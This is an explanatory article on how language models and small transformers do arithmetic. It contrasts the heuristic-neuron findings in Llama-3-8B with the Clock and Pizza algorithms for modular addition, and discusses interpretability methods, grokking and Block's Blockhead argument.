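# How language models do arithmetic: many narrow heuristics or a general algorithm, and what each means for machine thought

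## The question and the tools for looking inside a model

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token of a text. A token is a word, a piece of a word or, in some models, a whole number. These models can add and subtract, although no programmer wrote an addition routine into them. Whatever method they use developed during training and is stored in the network's numerical weights. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to recover such methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts it with work that treats a model as a black box and looks only at pairs of inputs and outputs.

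Arithmetic is a convenient test case because the right answers are known, researchers can list every input in a given range, and they can compare what they find inside a model with several good procedures people already know. Research so far has produced two accounts. In one, a language model adds up the contributions of many neurons, each of which responds to a narrow numerical pattern. In the other, a network turns numbers into sines and cosines and computes with them by a rule that holds for every input. The two accounts may be compatible, and both bear on an older dispute about whether a machine that gives the right answers is thinking.

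### Three ways to reach 158

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "226 - 68 =" as its running example. The correct next token is 158, which a machine could print for at least three reasons.

The machine could hold a lookup table, which has a separate entry for each input, and retrieve the answer instead of calculating it. One entry holds 158, the answer to 226 − 68. The answer to 227 − 68 has its own entry, and neither entry helps to fill in the other.

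A model could run an algorithm, which is a fixed procedure that gives the right answer for every input in its domain. Column subtraction, as taught in schools, is one. For 226 - 68, the ones column has 6 - 8, so we borrow from the tens to get 16 - 8 = 8. The tens column now has 1 - 6, so we borrow from the hundreds to get 11 - 6 = 5. That leaves 1 in the hundreds column, so the answer is 158. The same steps work for 903 - 417 or any other pair of numbers.

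Or it could combine heuristics, rules that each cover part of the problem. Suppose one rule raises the score of every number between 150 and 180 whenever the result lies in that range. Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron that behaves this way in Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta with about eight billion weights. Suppose two more rules, invented for this example, do the same for results between 140 and 165 and for results that end in 8. The last rule needs only the last digits of 226 and 68. Each rule raises the scores of many numbers, but 158 is the only number whose score all three raise.

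A score on a maths test can't distinguish between a lookup table, a general algorithm and a set of heuristics, because all three print the same answer. Mistakes offer hints, but a complete table and a correct algorithm agree on every prompt that the table covers. The three differ in how much work they share between inputs, and damaging them reveals this difference. Erasing one entry in the table makes only one prompt fail. Breaking the algorithm's borrowing step makes every subtraction that needs a borrow go wrong. Silencing the heuristic for results from 150 to 180 removes some of the support for answers in that range. A few of those prompts fail, others are still answered correctly because the remaining heuristics provide enough support, and the rest of arithmetic is unaffected.

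An algorithm can still include a small table of memorized answers. A pupil who does column subtraction, for example, remembers that 16 - 8 is 8. And a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, carries out the same series of matrix multiplications on every prompt, so in a trivial sense everything it does is a fixed procedure. The interesting question is what those multiplications do, at a higher level, with 226 and 68 as numbers.

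A model with eight billion weights may have room for a table of subtraction answers, since there are only 501,501 subtractions of whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 with no negative result. Finding out whether it stores them requires looking inside the model.

Philosophers have been particularly interested in lookup tables since 1981, when Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* described a machine now known as Blockhead. Its programmers list every conversation a person could type in an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible, and the machine stores the list. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It then repeats the search using the whole conversation so far. For an hour, it would pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and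 tries to tell them apart. Block roughly estimates that the list would contain 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe, but his argument only requires the machine to be logically possible. He says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because any intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers who thought of them beforehand. If he is right, two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation, yet only one of them be intelligent. Block uses the term psychologism for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, argues that the machine's failing lies in its linguistic behaviour instead. But anyone who accepts even part of Block's case needs to know how a machine produced its answers, as well as what they were, to decide whether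 it thinks.

### The prompt's path through a transformer

Llama-3-8B has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 1,000, so the model receives the prompt as four tokens: 226, the minus sign, 68 and the equals sign. The token for 226 doesn't contain the number's digits or any other information about it, so the model must have learned from text that 226 is even, ends in 6 and is larger than 68.

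The network first swaps each token for a vector, a long list of numbers, which gives four vectors at four positions. It then passes them through 32 layers. A layer does not overwrite the vectors it receives. It computes something from them and adds the result on, and the running total at each position is the residual stream. Barez and colleagues write the state after layer ℓ as the starting vectors plus everything that the layers have added so far:

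$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

The two terms in the bracket are the two parts of a layer. Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head computes weights over the current position and the earlier ones, then copies in a weighted blend of their information. The subtraction requires this step because the model makes its prediction at the last position, where the vector initially encodes only the equals sign. Attention has to bring in 226, the minus sign and 68. Nikankin and colleagues found that very few heads in Llama-3-8B matter for this, and that each of those copies information to the last position from just one other position, that of an operand or the operator.

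The other part is the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer, whose neurons act on one position at a time. Once both operands have reached the last position, the neurons there can respond to them jointly.

After the final layer, the network compares the vector at the last position with a stored direction for each token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. If the logit for 158 is the highest, 158 is the model's most probable next token. One run from prompt to scores is called a forward pass. During it, the model cannot write out intermediate steps or return to an earlier layer, so it must do any borrowing or carrying within 32 layers.

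Components' contributions can be added up like votes because each layer adds to the stream rather than overwriting it. The last vector is a sum of these contributions, so the logit for 158 is also a sum, with one term for each component that wrote to the stream. A rescaling step called normalisation complicates this slightly, but Barez and colleagues note that for a fixed input it acts roughly like multiplication by one common factor, which leaves the relative shares unchanged.

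### Neurons as keys and values

An MLP layer breaks down further, into single neurons. Leaving out a constant term, its output for an input vector *x* is

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, v_i, \qquad a_i(x) = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

Neuron *i* has an input vector *k* and an output vector *v*, both fixed once training ends. The product of *x* and *k* measures how well the current state matches what the neuron responds to. Applying a nonlinear function *f* to this product gives the activation *a*, a single number. A common choice of *f* turns negative numbers into zero. The neuron then adds *a* times *v* to the residual stream. If *a* is 3 and adding *v* once raises the logit for 158 by 0.5, the neuron raises it by 1.5. Llama-3-8B computes its activations with a more complicated, gated formula, but the sum over neurons has the same form.

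Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to read this equation in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. The vector *k* is a key that matches some pattern in the text, and *v* is the value stored with it, which raises the probability of tokens likely to come next. They tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each of 160 neurons, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns the passages shared. The students found at least one for every neuron. For example, one neuron responded to text that breaks off partway through a time range, such as "from 11:00 am to".

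The evidence about values is weaker. Geva and colleagues checked how often the token that a neuron promotes most was the one that followed its best-matching passage. This almost never happened in the lower layers, and the rate rose to about 3.5 per cent in the upper ones. Chance would give 0.0004 per cent, so keys and values are linked, but only loosely.

Measurements suggest that an MLP layer doesn't work like a lookup table with one entry per input, although the vocabulary of keys, values and memories makes it sound like one. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the neurons in a layer. In at least roughly 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single neuron in it. The sum holds for every layer of this design, whatever the neurons do, but *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*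 (2025) calls the memory language only "one interpretation" of it.

Nikankin and colleagues applied the key-value reading to arithmetic, with numerical patterns as keys and candidate answers as values. But Barez and colleagues point out that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so a label that fits a neuron on subtraction prompts may not describe most of what it does on other prompts.

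### Intervening on a model and reading its state

To find out which components do the subtraction, researchers interfere with them. In activation patching they replace a component's activity on one prompt with its activity on another and watch the output. Nikankin and colleagues would run the model on "21 + 17 =", save the activity, then run "226 - 68 =" with one saved piece spliced in. If that piece matters, probability should drain away from 158 and towards 38. Their measure of the effect, with *r* for the original answer, *r′* for the other one and a star for probabilities after the splice, is

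$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right) - 1$$

In a made-up example, patching halves the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises that of 38 from 0.001 to 0.01. The rise makes the first ratio 10 and the fall makes the second 2. Their average is 6, so E is 5. Most of E comes from the rise, which is far too small to change what the model prints. E is therefore better for ranking components than for judging how much any of them matters in absolute terms. Patching gives causal evidence that a component carries something that differs between the two prompts, but it doesn't show what the component computes, and it misses anything that works the same way on both prompts. If the second prompt had also been a subtraction, the parts that register the minus sign would hardly have shown up.

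In ablation, a blunter method, the researcher removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts, then tests what the model can still do. Setting it to zero may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, which may cause some of the damage. Using the average disrupts the network less, but it leaves in place whatever all the prompts have in common. If performance collapses, the model was relying on the component, at least under those conditions. If performance doesn't change, the component may still have been working, because, as Barez and colleagues warn, networks often contain redundant pathways, and one can cover for another.

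Turned around, ablation can test a whole circuit, the subset of components that carries out a given task. Keep the circuit running, replace everything else with averages, and measure faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that remains. Nikankin and colleagues take the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token, which is 1 when the model is right. Call this NL. For a circuit *c*, the full model *M* and a model with every component averaged out, written ∅, faithfulness is

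$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\varnothing)}{NL(M) - NL(\varnothing)}$$

If NL were 0.4 with everything averaged out and 0.976 with only the circuit running, F would be 0.576 / 0.6, or 0.96. They report this same average for their arithmetic circuits in Llama-3-8B over addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. That is high compared with the 60 to 80 per cent of behaviour that Barez and colleagues say a circuit usually explains, though the measures differ. But the circuit included most of the model's MLP layers, so much of the network was still running. F also doesn't measure accuracy. In the made-up example, an NL of 0.976 means that a wrong token scored slightly higher than 158. High faithfulness shows that the search has found the right region of the network, but not whether that region holds a table, an algorithm or a set of heuristics.

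Other tools read the model's intermediate states without changing the computation. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from the vector at a given layer and position. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes to pick the right answer out of 1,000 candidates and tested them on prompts not used in training. The probes succeeded only at the last position and only from layer 16 onwards, which suggests that the answer forms in the second half of the network. A successful probe shows that the information can be extracted from the vector, but not that the model uses it. A powerful enough probe might also do some of the arithmetic itself, from a vector that only records both operands. Barez and colleagues describe a standard check, which is to train the same probe on random labels. If it does well on those too, its success on the real labels is weak evidence about what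 the model represents.

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no training. It applies the network's own final scoring step to the vector at a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. The result is a list of the tokens that the model would favour if it stopped there. Nikankin and colleagues apply the same step to the output vector of a single neuron to find out which numbers the neuron promotes. The method assumes that vectors at middle layers are already in the format that the final scoring step uses, but often they aren't. Like a probe, the lens is only observational, so a token that appears in it may have no influence on the model's output.

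### Numbers on a clock face

The account based on sines and cosines includes a hypothesis about how a network represents numbers, which none of these tools supplies. We can explain that hypothesis with an ordinary clock.

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number. On a clock, which wraps around at 12, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14 and 14 − 12 = 2. Turning the hour hand gives the same answer. Each hour is 30 degrees, so nine o'clock is at 270 degrees and five more hours add 150. The total is 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60 degrees, so the hand ends at two o'clock without any need to subtract 12.

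A network needs two numbers to store the position of the hand: the height of the tip above or below the centre and its distance to the right or left. As the hours pass, the height traces a cosine wave and the sideways distance a sine wave, each repeating every 12 hours. A wave with a single period is called a Fourier component. A faster hand that goes round every two hours would point up at even hours and down at odd ones, and one that goes round every three would show the hour's remainder on division by 3.

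Any function on a finite run of integers can be written as a sum of sine and cosine waves plus a constant. For the twelve hours of the clock, waves with periods 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and 2 are enough. The constant takes one coefficient, the first five periods take two each (a sine and a cosine) and the period of 2 takes one, which makes twelve coefficients for twelve values. Because a Fourier analysis always succeeds, even on a list of random numbers, finding Fourier components inside a network is not evidence of anything by itself. It is evidence when a few periods account for nearly all of the pattern, since a random list would generally need them all.

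A dial can do part of ordinary subtraction, even though ordinary subtraction doesn't wrap round. On a dial with ten marks, 36 degrees apart, the hand shows only the last digit of a number. For 226 − 68 = 158, the hand is at 216 degrees for 226 and 288 degrees for 68. Subtracting the angles gives -72 degrees, which is the same direction as 288 degrees, the mark for 8, and so gives the correct last digit. This method doesn't need the borrow that column subtraction needs in the units. But 8, 158 and 258 all share the same mark, so a network that computed this way would need more dials or a separate record of the number's size.

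## How a small transformer learns to add on a circle

The algorithmic account comes from a network small enough for researchers to examine almost completely. Nanda and Lieberum first described it in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022), a post on the AI Alignment Forum. Nanda, Chan and colleagues gave the full account in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023).

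The network only does addition modulo 113, which is like adding on a clock face with 113 marks, numbered from 0 to 112. Given the tokens "100 50 =", it should output 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. It has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. Each number is a single token, as in Llama-3-8B.

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of them, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. By the end of training it answered nearly all of the test pairs correctly. It had not been shown the answers to those pairs, so it must have learned some kind of rule rather than only memorising. Nanda and colleagues worked out the rule from the weights and called it Fourier multiplication. It is now known as the Clock algorithm.

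### Adding the angles

Each number has a position on a dial with 113 marks. Adding 1 to the number moves the position forward by *k* marks, where *k* is the frequency. The trained network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, the number 1 is at mark 14, 2 is at mark 28, and 9 is at mark 13, since 9 × 14 = 126 and the dial wraps round at 113. No two numbers from 0 to 112 share a mark, because 113 is prime. In radians, where a full turn is 2π, the angle for a number *a* is *w*ₖ*a*, with *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113.

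The network first turns each number into a position on a circle. Its embedding matrix, which holds the starting vector for every token, contains the cosine and sine of each number's angle at each frequency. At frequency 14, the number 100 lands on mark 44, an angle of 140.2 degrees, with a cosine of −0.768 and a sine of 0.640. The number 50 lands on mark 22, or 70.1 degrees, with a cosine of 0.341 and a sine of 0.940.

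Next it needs the position for the sum. The two angles add up to 210.3 degrees, but the network holds cosines and sines rather than angles, so it has to combine those. The angle-sum identities from school trigonometry do this. With α for the first angle, *w*ₖ*a*, and β for the second, *w*ₖ*b*, they are:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

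(The paper misprints the first identity, repeating cos(*w*ₖ*a*) in the first product.) For 100 and 50, the cosine is −0.262 − 0.602 = −0.864 and the sine is 0.218 − 0.722 = −0.504, so the hand points at mark 66. That is also the mark for 37, because 37 × 14 = 518, which is four full turns and 66 marks. No step checks whether the sum has passed 112, because numbers 113 apart share the same mark on the dial.

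Finally, the network compares this position with the mark for every candidate answer *c*:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

The result is 1 when the two positions coincide and less than 1 otherwise. The cosine and sine of *w*ₖ*c* are constants for each *c*, so the output weights can store them, and this step takes only multiplication by constants and addition. At frequency 14, the answer 37 gets 1, and the answer 38, which is 14 marks further round, gets 0.712.

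The network does this at all five frequencies and adds the results. If the frequencies counted equally, four of the 113 candidates would score as follows:

| Frequency | 37 (correct) | 38 | 45 | 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
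| Sum | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are 53 and 21, which tie at 2.59. The trained network gives the five frequencies somewhat different weights, so its logits aren't exact multiples of these sums.

### Why one frequency is not enough

At frequency 14, the answer 45 scores almost as high as 37 because the two numbers are 8 apart, and eight steps of 14 marks make 112, one mark short of a full turn. Frequency 35 puts them nearly opposite each other, so adding it drops the score for 45 far below the score for 37. But both frequencies place 53 close to 37. Adding frequency 52 separates those two clearly.

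In principle, frequency 14 would be enough by itself, because 37 always comes out ahead. But the lead is so small that the network would have to multiply its cosines by about 4,500 to make 37 a thousand times as probable as 45. With five equally weighted frequencies, multiplying the cosines by about 3 gives 37 the same lead over 53 and 21. Training also uses weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. This makes the solution with several frequencies much easier to maintain, because it needs smaller weights.

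In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of using more frequencies in a simpler network, which has no attention and adds modulo 23. They compared versions with the same 128 neurons but different numbers of frequencies. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a network gives to the right answer, so a perfect score is 0. It fell from 1.64 with one frequency to 0.029 with four and about 3 × 10⁻⁸ with eight.

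### How the network multiplies

The identities multiply a function of *a* by a function of *b*. Adding vectors can't produce such a product, so some other part of the network must compute it.

Attention does part of the multiplication. The weight a head places on the first number is close to 0.5 plus a wave in *a* minus the same wave in *b*. This formula accounts for 98 to 99 per cent of the variation in each of the four heads. The head then multiplies that weight by the information it copies, which also consists of waves. In two heads this yields the required products, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The weights in the other two heads vary in opposite directions, so the variation cancels out and together they just amplify all five frequencies.

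Nanda and colleagues describe the raw score behind each head's attention weight as a lookup table on the input number, and the embedding matrix is also a lookup table. So the network retrieves stored values, but each table has only 113 entries, one per number, and the network has to compute the result of combining two numbers.

The rest of the multiplication must take place in the neurons. Each one adds up its inputs and applies a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. He and colleagues explain how this can multiply two numbers. Squaring a sum gives (*u* + *v*)² = *u*² + 2*uv* + *v*², which includes the product *uv*. ReLU equals half of *x* plus half of the absolute value of *x*, and the absolute value, like a square, treats positive and negative inputs alike. To test the idea, they replaced ReLU in their trained network with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100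 per cent with a square or an absolute value. It fell to about 4 per cent, the same as guessing among 23 answers, with *x* or *x*³, which lack this symmetry.

### Evidence from the weights and from removing frequencies

Waves can describe any list of numbers, so the important finding is that the network needs only a few. The embedding matrix could use 56 frequencies, but only six are appreciably large, and later parts of the network make significant use of only five. As a function of both inputs, the logits have 20 sizeable Fourier components out of 12,769.

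The weights also show what the network reads from its neurons. The matrix that converts 512 neuron activations into 113 logits could read as many as 113 independent directions, but its rank is only about 10. These ten directions are a cosine and a sine direction for each of the five frequencies. An approximation that uses only these ten differs from the full matrix by less than 0.55 per cent, measured by its norm. Nanda and colleagues found that the neuron activations along each direction match the cosine or sine of *w*ₖ(*a*+*b*), with 93 to 98 per cent of the variance explained. This is good evidence for the middle step of the algorithm, because the researchers found the directions from the output weights alone, and the activations along them could have followed a different pattern.

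Single neurons follow the same pattern. For 433 of the 512, a formula with products of sines and cosines at one frequency explains over 85 per cent of the variance in activation. When the researchers replaced the real activations of all 433 with the formula's values, loss rose by 3 per cent and accuracy didn't change.

If the network uses this algorithm, every logit should be a weighted sum of five cosines of *w*ₖ(*a*+*b*−*c*). The network produces over 1.4 million logits, one for each candidate answer to each pair of inputs, and a sum of this form with five fitted weights explains 95 per cent of their variance.

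The researchers removed parts of the computation to test whether the remaining 5 per cent mattered. The intact network's loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, while guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73. Blocking the ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, slightly worse than guessing. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits also clearly increased the loss. Deleting everything except those five frequencies reduced it by 70 per cent. This improvement is tiny in absolute terms because the network was already almost perfect, but it shows that the rest of the logits wasn't helping.

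These tests also distinguish the network from a table with one entry per pair, because each frequency contributes to the scores for all 12,769 pairs.

Four more training runs, differing only in their random starting weights, gave the same result with three or four key frequencies each. Nanda and colleagues found variants of the algorithm in every network they trained with weight decay that learned to generalize, although other researchers later described a different circuit for the same task. The explanation isn't complete even for the original network. The formulas fit 79 of its neurons less well, and the test that replaced neurons with formulas didn't replace those 79. Looking back at *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda later wrote that "even this model has some details we didn't fully understand".

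### From stored answers to a rule

At first, the network memorized its training pairs instead of using the Clock algorithm. It had memorized them within about 1,400 epochs, or passes through the training data, but its accuracy on the test pairs remained low. Around epoch 10,000, test accuracy rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed improvement in 2022 and named it grokking. According to Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

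Judging by its outputs alone, the network seems to stay the same for thousands of epochs and then suddenly switch methods. Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, so they could check whether this was true with two measures.

- **Restricted loss** keeps the key frequencies in the logits and deletes everything else. If it is low, the Clock algorithm already works without help.
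- **Excluded loss** deletes only the key frequencies, and the researchers measured it on the training pairs. If it is low, the network can still produce those answers from memory. Stored answers follow no particular period, so they should be spread over many frequencies and hardly suffer when five disappear.

Until epoch 1,400, excluded loss fell together with training loss, and restricted loss stayed high. The network was memorizing and did not use the key frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, ordinary training and test loss barely changed, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss started to fall, so the training answers increasingly depended on the Clock circuit. The researchers call this period circuit formation. In the cleanup phase, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay removed the memorized component. The sum of the squared weights dropped sharply, and test loss dropped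 too.

Most of the rule was in place before test accuracy jumped. During circuit formation, the memorized component still contributed to the logits, and on pairs it had not memorized, this contribution was noise that hid the right answer. Keeping only the key frequencies removed the noise and showed that the network generalized earlier than its ordinary test accuracy suggested.

This is a rare case in which researchers could look inside a network and follow its change from retrieving answers to computing them. The network got its training pairs right at both epoch 1,400 and epoch 14,000, so a judge who asked only about those pairs would not have noticed that its method had changed. Block's argument depends on this kind of hidden difference in method. The change was gradual, and at epoch 5,000 stored answers and the circuit both contributed to the network's output.

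Beckmann and Queloz, writing as philosophers, treat such a change as a sign of what they call principled understanding, which a model has when it stops relying on memorized facts and finds a compact circuit that connects them. The Clock algorithm fits that definition well, since a handful of waves replaces thousands of separate answers. The achievement is very narrow, though, because the network has no token for 113 or any larger number and uses 37 only as a position on a circle.

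### What makes a network give up its stored answers

Nanda and colleagues propose an explanation, though they call the evidence only suggestive. Memorizing more training pairs requires larger weights, while the rule needs weights of the same size however many pairs it covers. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so beyond some number of pairs, the rule achieves the same training loss with a smaller penalty.

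Their other experiments fit this idea. With 10 or 20 per cent of the pairs, the network memorized them and still hadn't generalized after 40,000 epochs. With 30 to 50 per cent it grokked, and with 60 per cent or more it generalized at once. Changing the modulus had a similar effect. There are only 2,809 pairs modulo 53, and networks trained on 30 per cent of them didn't generalize until the researchers made weight decay five times as strong. Networks trained on 30 per cent of the pairs modulo 401, or about 48,000, learned the rule without a memorizing phase. The researchers also trained a network on ordinary five-digit addition, using new random numbers at every step. It almost never saw the same sum twice, and it improved on old and new sums at the same time. When they limited it to 700 examples, it memorized those first and generalized later.

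Without weight decay, the network that added modulo 113 never grokked. Its excluded loss didn't rise either, so the circuit apparently never formed. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could replace weight decay at moderate rates. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) maps which combinations of learning rate and weight decay make a small transformer that adds modulo 23 grok rather than just memorize, and fits the boundary with a curve on which the product of the two settings is constant. That product determines how much each training step shrinks the weights, so on this fit a network groks when the shrinkage per step is large enough.

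In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues give a theoretical reason why memorization tends to come first. Early in training, a network behaves roughly like a simpler model with fixed features. They prove that in this period, no model that treats the numbers as interchangeable labels can do well on modular addition unless it has seen at least a constant fraction of all pairs. Networks eventually leave this period, and the proof then no longer applies.

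Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, argue that weight decay is not a sufficient explanation. In their analysis, it spreads the number vectors out evenly, but this helps with a test pair only if some training pairs are close enough to it. They report that they could cap test accuracy by choosing which pairs to train on. If they are right, these small networks score nearly perfectly partly because their training pairs happened to cover the whole grid. A network whose training pairs missed parts of the grid might learn something like the rule and still fail on pairs in those parts.

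### Why training favours waves

None of this explains why gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, arrives at sines and cosines. Two theoretical studies from 2026 propose an explanation for two-layer networks without attention.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, start from the training data. Fix the first number at 5, and the right answer is always the second number moved five marks round the dial. The whole addition table is a collection of such shifts. Shifting a wave gives the same wave with its peaks in new places, while shifting most other patterns gives a different pattern. In mathematical terms, the waves are the eigenvectors that all the shifts have in common. When the starting weights are small, the main part of each training update depends on the data through these shifts. Each frequency then grows or shrinks separately within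 each neuron, according to an equation of this form:

$$\frac{d\hat{u}_r}{dt} \approx C\,\hat{w}_r\,\overline{\hat{v}_r} - \lambda\,\hat{u}_r$$

Here *u*, *v* and *w* are a neuron's weights for the first number, the second number and the answer. A hat with subscript *r* marks the part of those weights with frequency *r*, and the bar marks a complex conjugate, which keeps track of phase. *C* is a constant and λ is the strength of weight decay. Suppose all three parts have the same size *s* and their phases line up. The first term is then *C* times *s*², and the second is λ times *s*, so the frequency grows only if *s* is larger than λ/*C*. Weight decay makes frequencies that start below this threshold die away.

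He and colleagues assume the network uses waves and study how one frequency comes to dominate each neuron. A neuron's random starting weights contain some of every frequency. A frequency grows faster the stronger it already is and the closer its output phase is to twice its input phase. The growth rate is proportional to the cosine of *D*, the angle by which the output phase misses that target. Suppose two frequencies start out equally strong, one with a mismatch of 10 degrees and the other with 80. The first initially grows nearly six times as fast. Growth also speeds up alignment, so its lead widens until it dominates the neuron. The researchers call this a lottery because the random starting weights decide the winner, not any special property of frequencies such as 14 or 35. That would explain why Nanda and colleagues got a different set of frequencies each time they changed the random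 seed.

A single neuron in this network adds poorly because its output mixes the wave that peaks at the right answer with other waves that don't. But in a large enough network, neurons of the same frequency end up with evenly spread phases, and most of the unwanted waves cancel when the neurons' outputs are added. He and colleagues describe this as majority voting. They prove that with every frequency present and the phases perfectly balanced, the sum has its highest peak at the right answer and smaller false peaks at the doubles of the two inputs. For example, 20 + 10 modulo 23 is 7. Up to a common factor, 7 scores 10.5, the doubles, 17 and 20, score 4.75 each, and all the other answers score −1. Increasing the common factor widens these gaps and can bring the probability the network gives the right answer as close to 1 as you like.

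The proofs rely on strong assumptions, including small starting weights. The work of He and colleagues also assumes neurons that square their input and training on every pair. The proofs don't directly cover a transformer with attention, let alone a language model trained on text.

The 2026 experiments also suggest that a network can begin to develop a general rule while it is memorizing. In them, He and colleagues trained a network on 75 per cent of the pairs modulo 23 and examined it at the end of memorization. It correctly answered the training pairs and any test pairs that were training pairs in reverse order, but failed on the rest. Its neurons had already begun to settle on single frequencies, with traces of others that weight decay later pruned, so what it had learned was closer to a distorted version of the waves than to a list of stored answers. The transformer modulo 113, by contrast,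 did not use its key frequencies during memorization. The two networks differ in design, size of task and share of pairs seen, so both descriptions may be accurate.

Wang and colleagues gave 10 per cent of the training pairs random answers to make memorization easier to detect. No rule predicts a random answer, so a network can only reproduce one by memorizing it. Without weight decay, their network reproduced every training answer, including the random ones, but got none of the test pairs right. With a little weight decay, it learned the rule and still memorized the random answers, reaching almost 100 per cent accuracy on the ordinary pairs, the random ones and the test pairs. When they made weight decay five times as strong, the network still generalized but no longer reproduced the random answers.

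## How uniform and how exact the circular method is

Most of the evidence for the Clock algorithm comes from one small transformer and a few retrained copies. A modest change to the architecture can produce a network that also places numbers on circles and adds perfectly, but computes the sum from those circles differently.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two one-layer transformers that add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. In the other, the researchers fixed the attention weights so that the last position always received both numbers in equal amounts. Fixed weights can't do the multiplying that attention did in the transformer that added modulo 113, yet the second network also reached 100 per cent accuracy.

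### Averaging points instead of adding angles

Zhong and colleagues call its method the Pizza algorithm. The network averages two points on a circle instead of adding two angles. For 9 + 5 on an ordinary clock, the midpoint between nine o'clock and five o'clock lies towards seven o'clock, halfway from the centre to the rim. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies in the same direction but further out, and the midpoint of 12 and 2 lies in the opposite direction, towards one o'clock. All three pairs add up to 2 on the clock, and every pair that does so has its midpoint on the line through one and seven. Pairs that add up to 3 have their midpoints on a line 15 degrees further round. The network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on, or in practice which thin slice of the disc it falls in.

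Doubling the angle turns the line into an answer. Seven o'clock is at 210 degrees, and twice that is 420, a full turn plus 60, which is two o'clock. One o'clock is at 30 degrees, and doubling that also gives 60. In the notation of the Clock algorithm, the score for a candidate answer *c* at one frequency is

$$\left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The second factor is the Clock algorithm's score. The first is the midpoint's distance from the centre.

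Averaging requires only addition, but doubling the angle requires a nonlinear step. Absolute values are enough for that step, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. When *t* is 20 degrees, the first expression is 0.60 and the second is 0.77. Two ReLU neurons can together produce an absolute value, one for positive inputs and one for negative. Trained networks use a more complicated combination than this, according to Zhong and colleagues.

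The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the dial. The midpoints of 10 and 4, of 9 and 3 and of 11 and 5 are all at the centre, although the sums are 2, 12 and 4. On a dial with 59 marks no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close, and the scores for those pairs are so low that small errors can change the answer. Using several frequencies helps because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle usually isn't on the others. When the researchers kept only one circle of the fixed-attention network, it answered 32.8 per cent of pairs correctly. With three circles it reached 91.4 per cent (a footnote gives 99.7), and with six, 100 per cent. The network with ordinary attention needed only three circles to reach 100 per cent.

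### Are there really two methods?

Zhong and colleagues use two measurements to tell the methods apart. Distance irrelevance is the variation in the right answer's score among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*, divided by its variation over all pairs. It should be low for the Pizza algorithm, in which the difference largely fixes the score. It was 0.17 in the network with fixed attention and 0.85 in the one with ordinary attention. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly the scores respond to small changes in the vectors for *a* and *b*. The fixed-attention network scored 99.37 per cent, which fits averaging, because averaging treats the two vectors alike. The network with ordinary attention scored 33.36 per cent, which fits multiplication, where the effect of changing one vector depends on the other.

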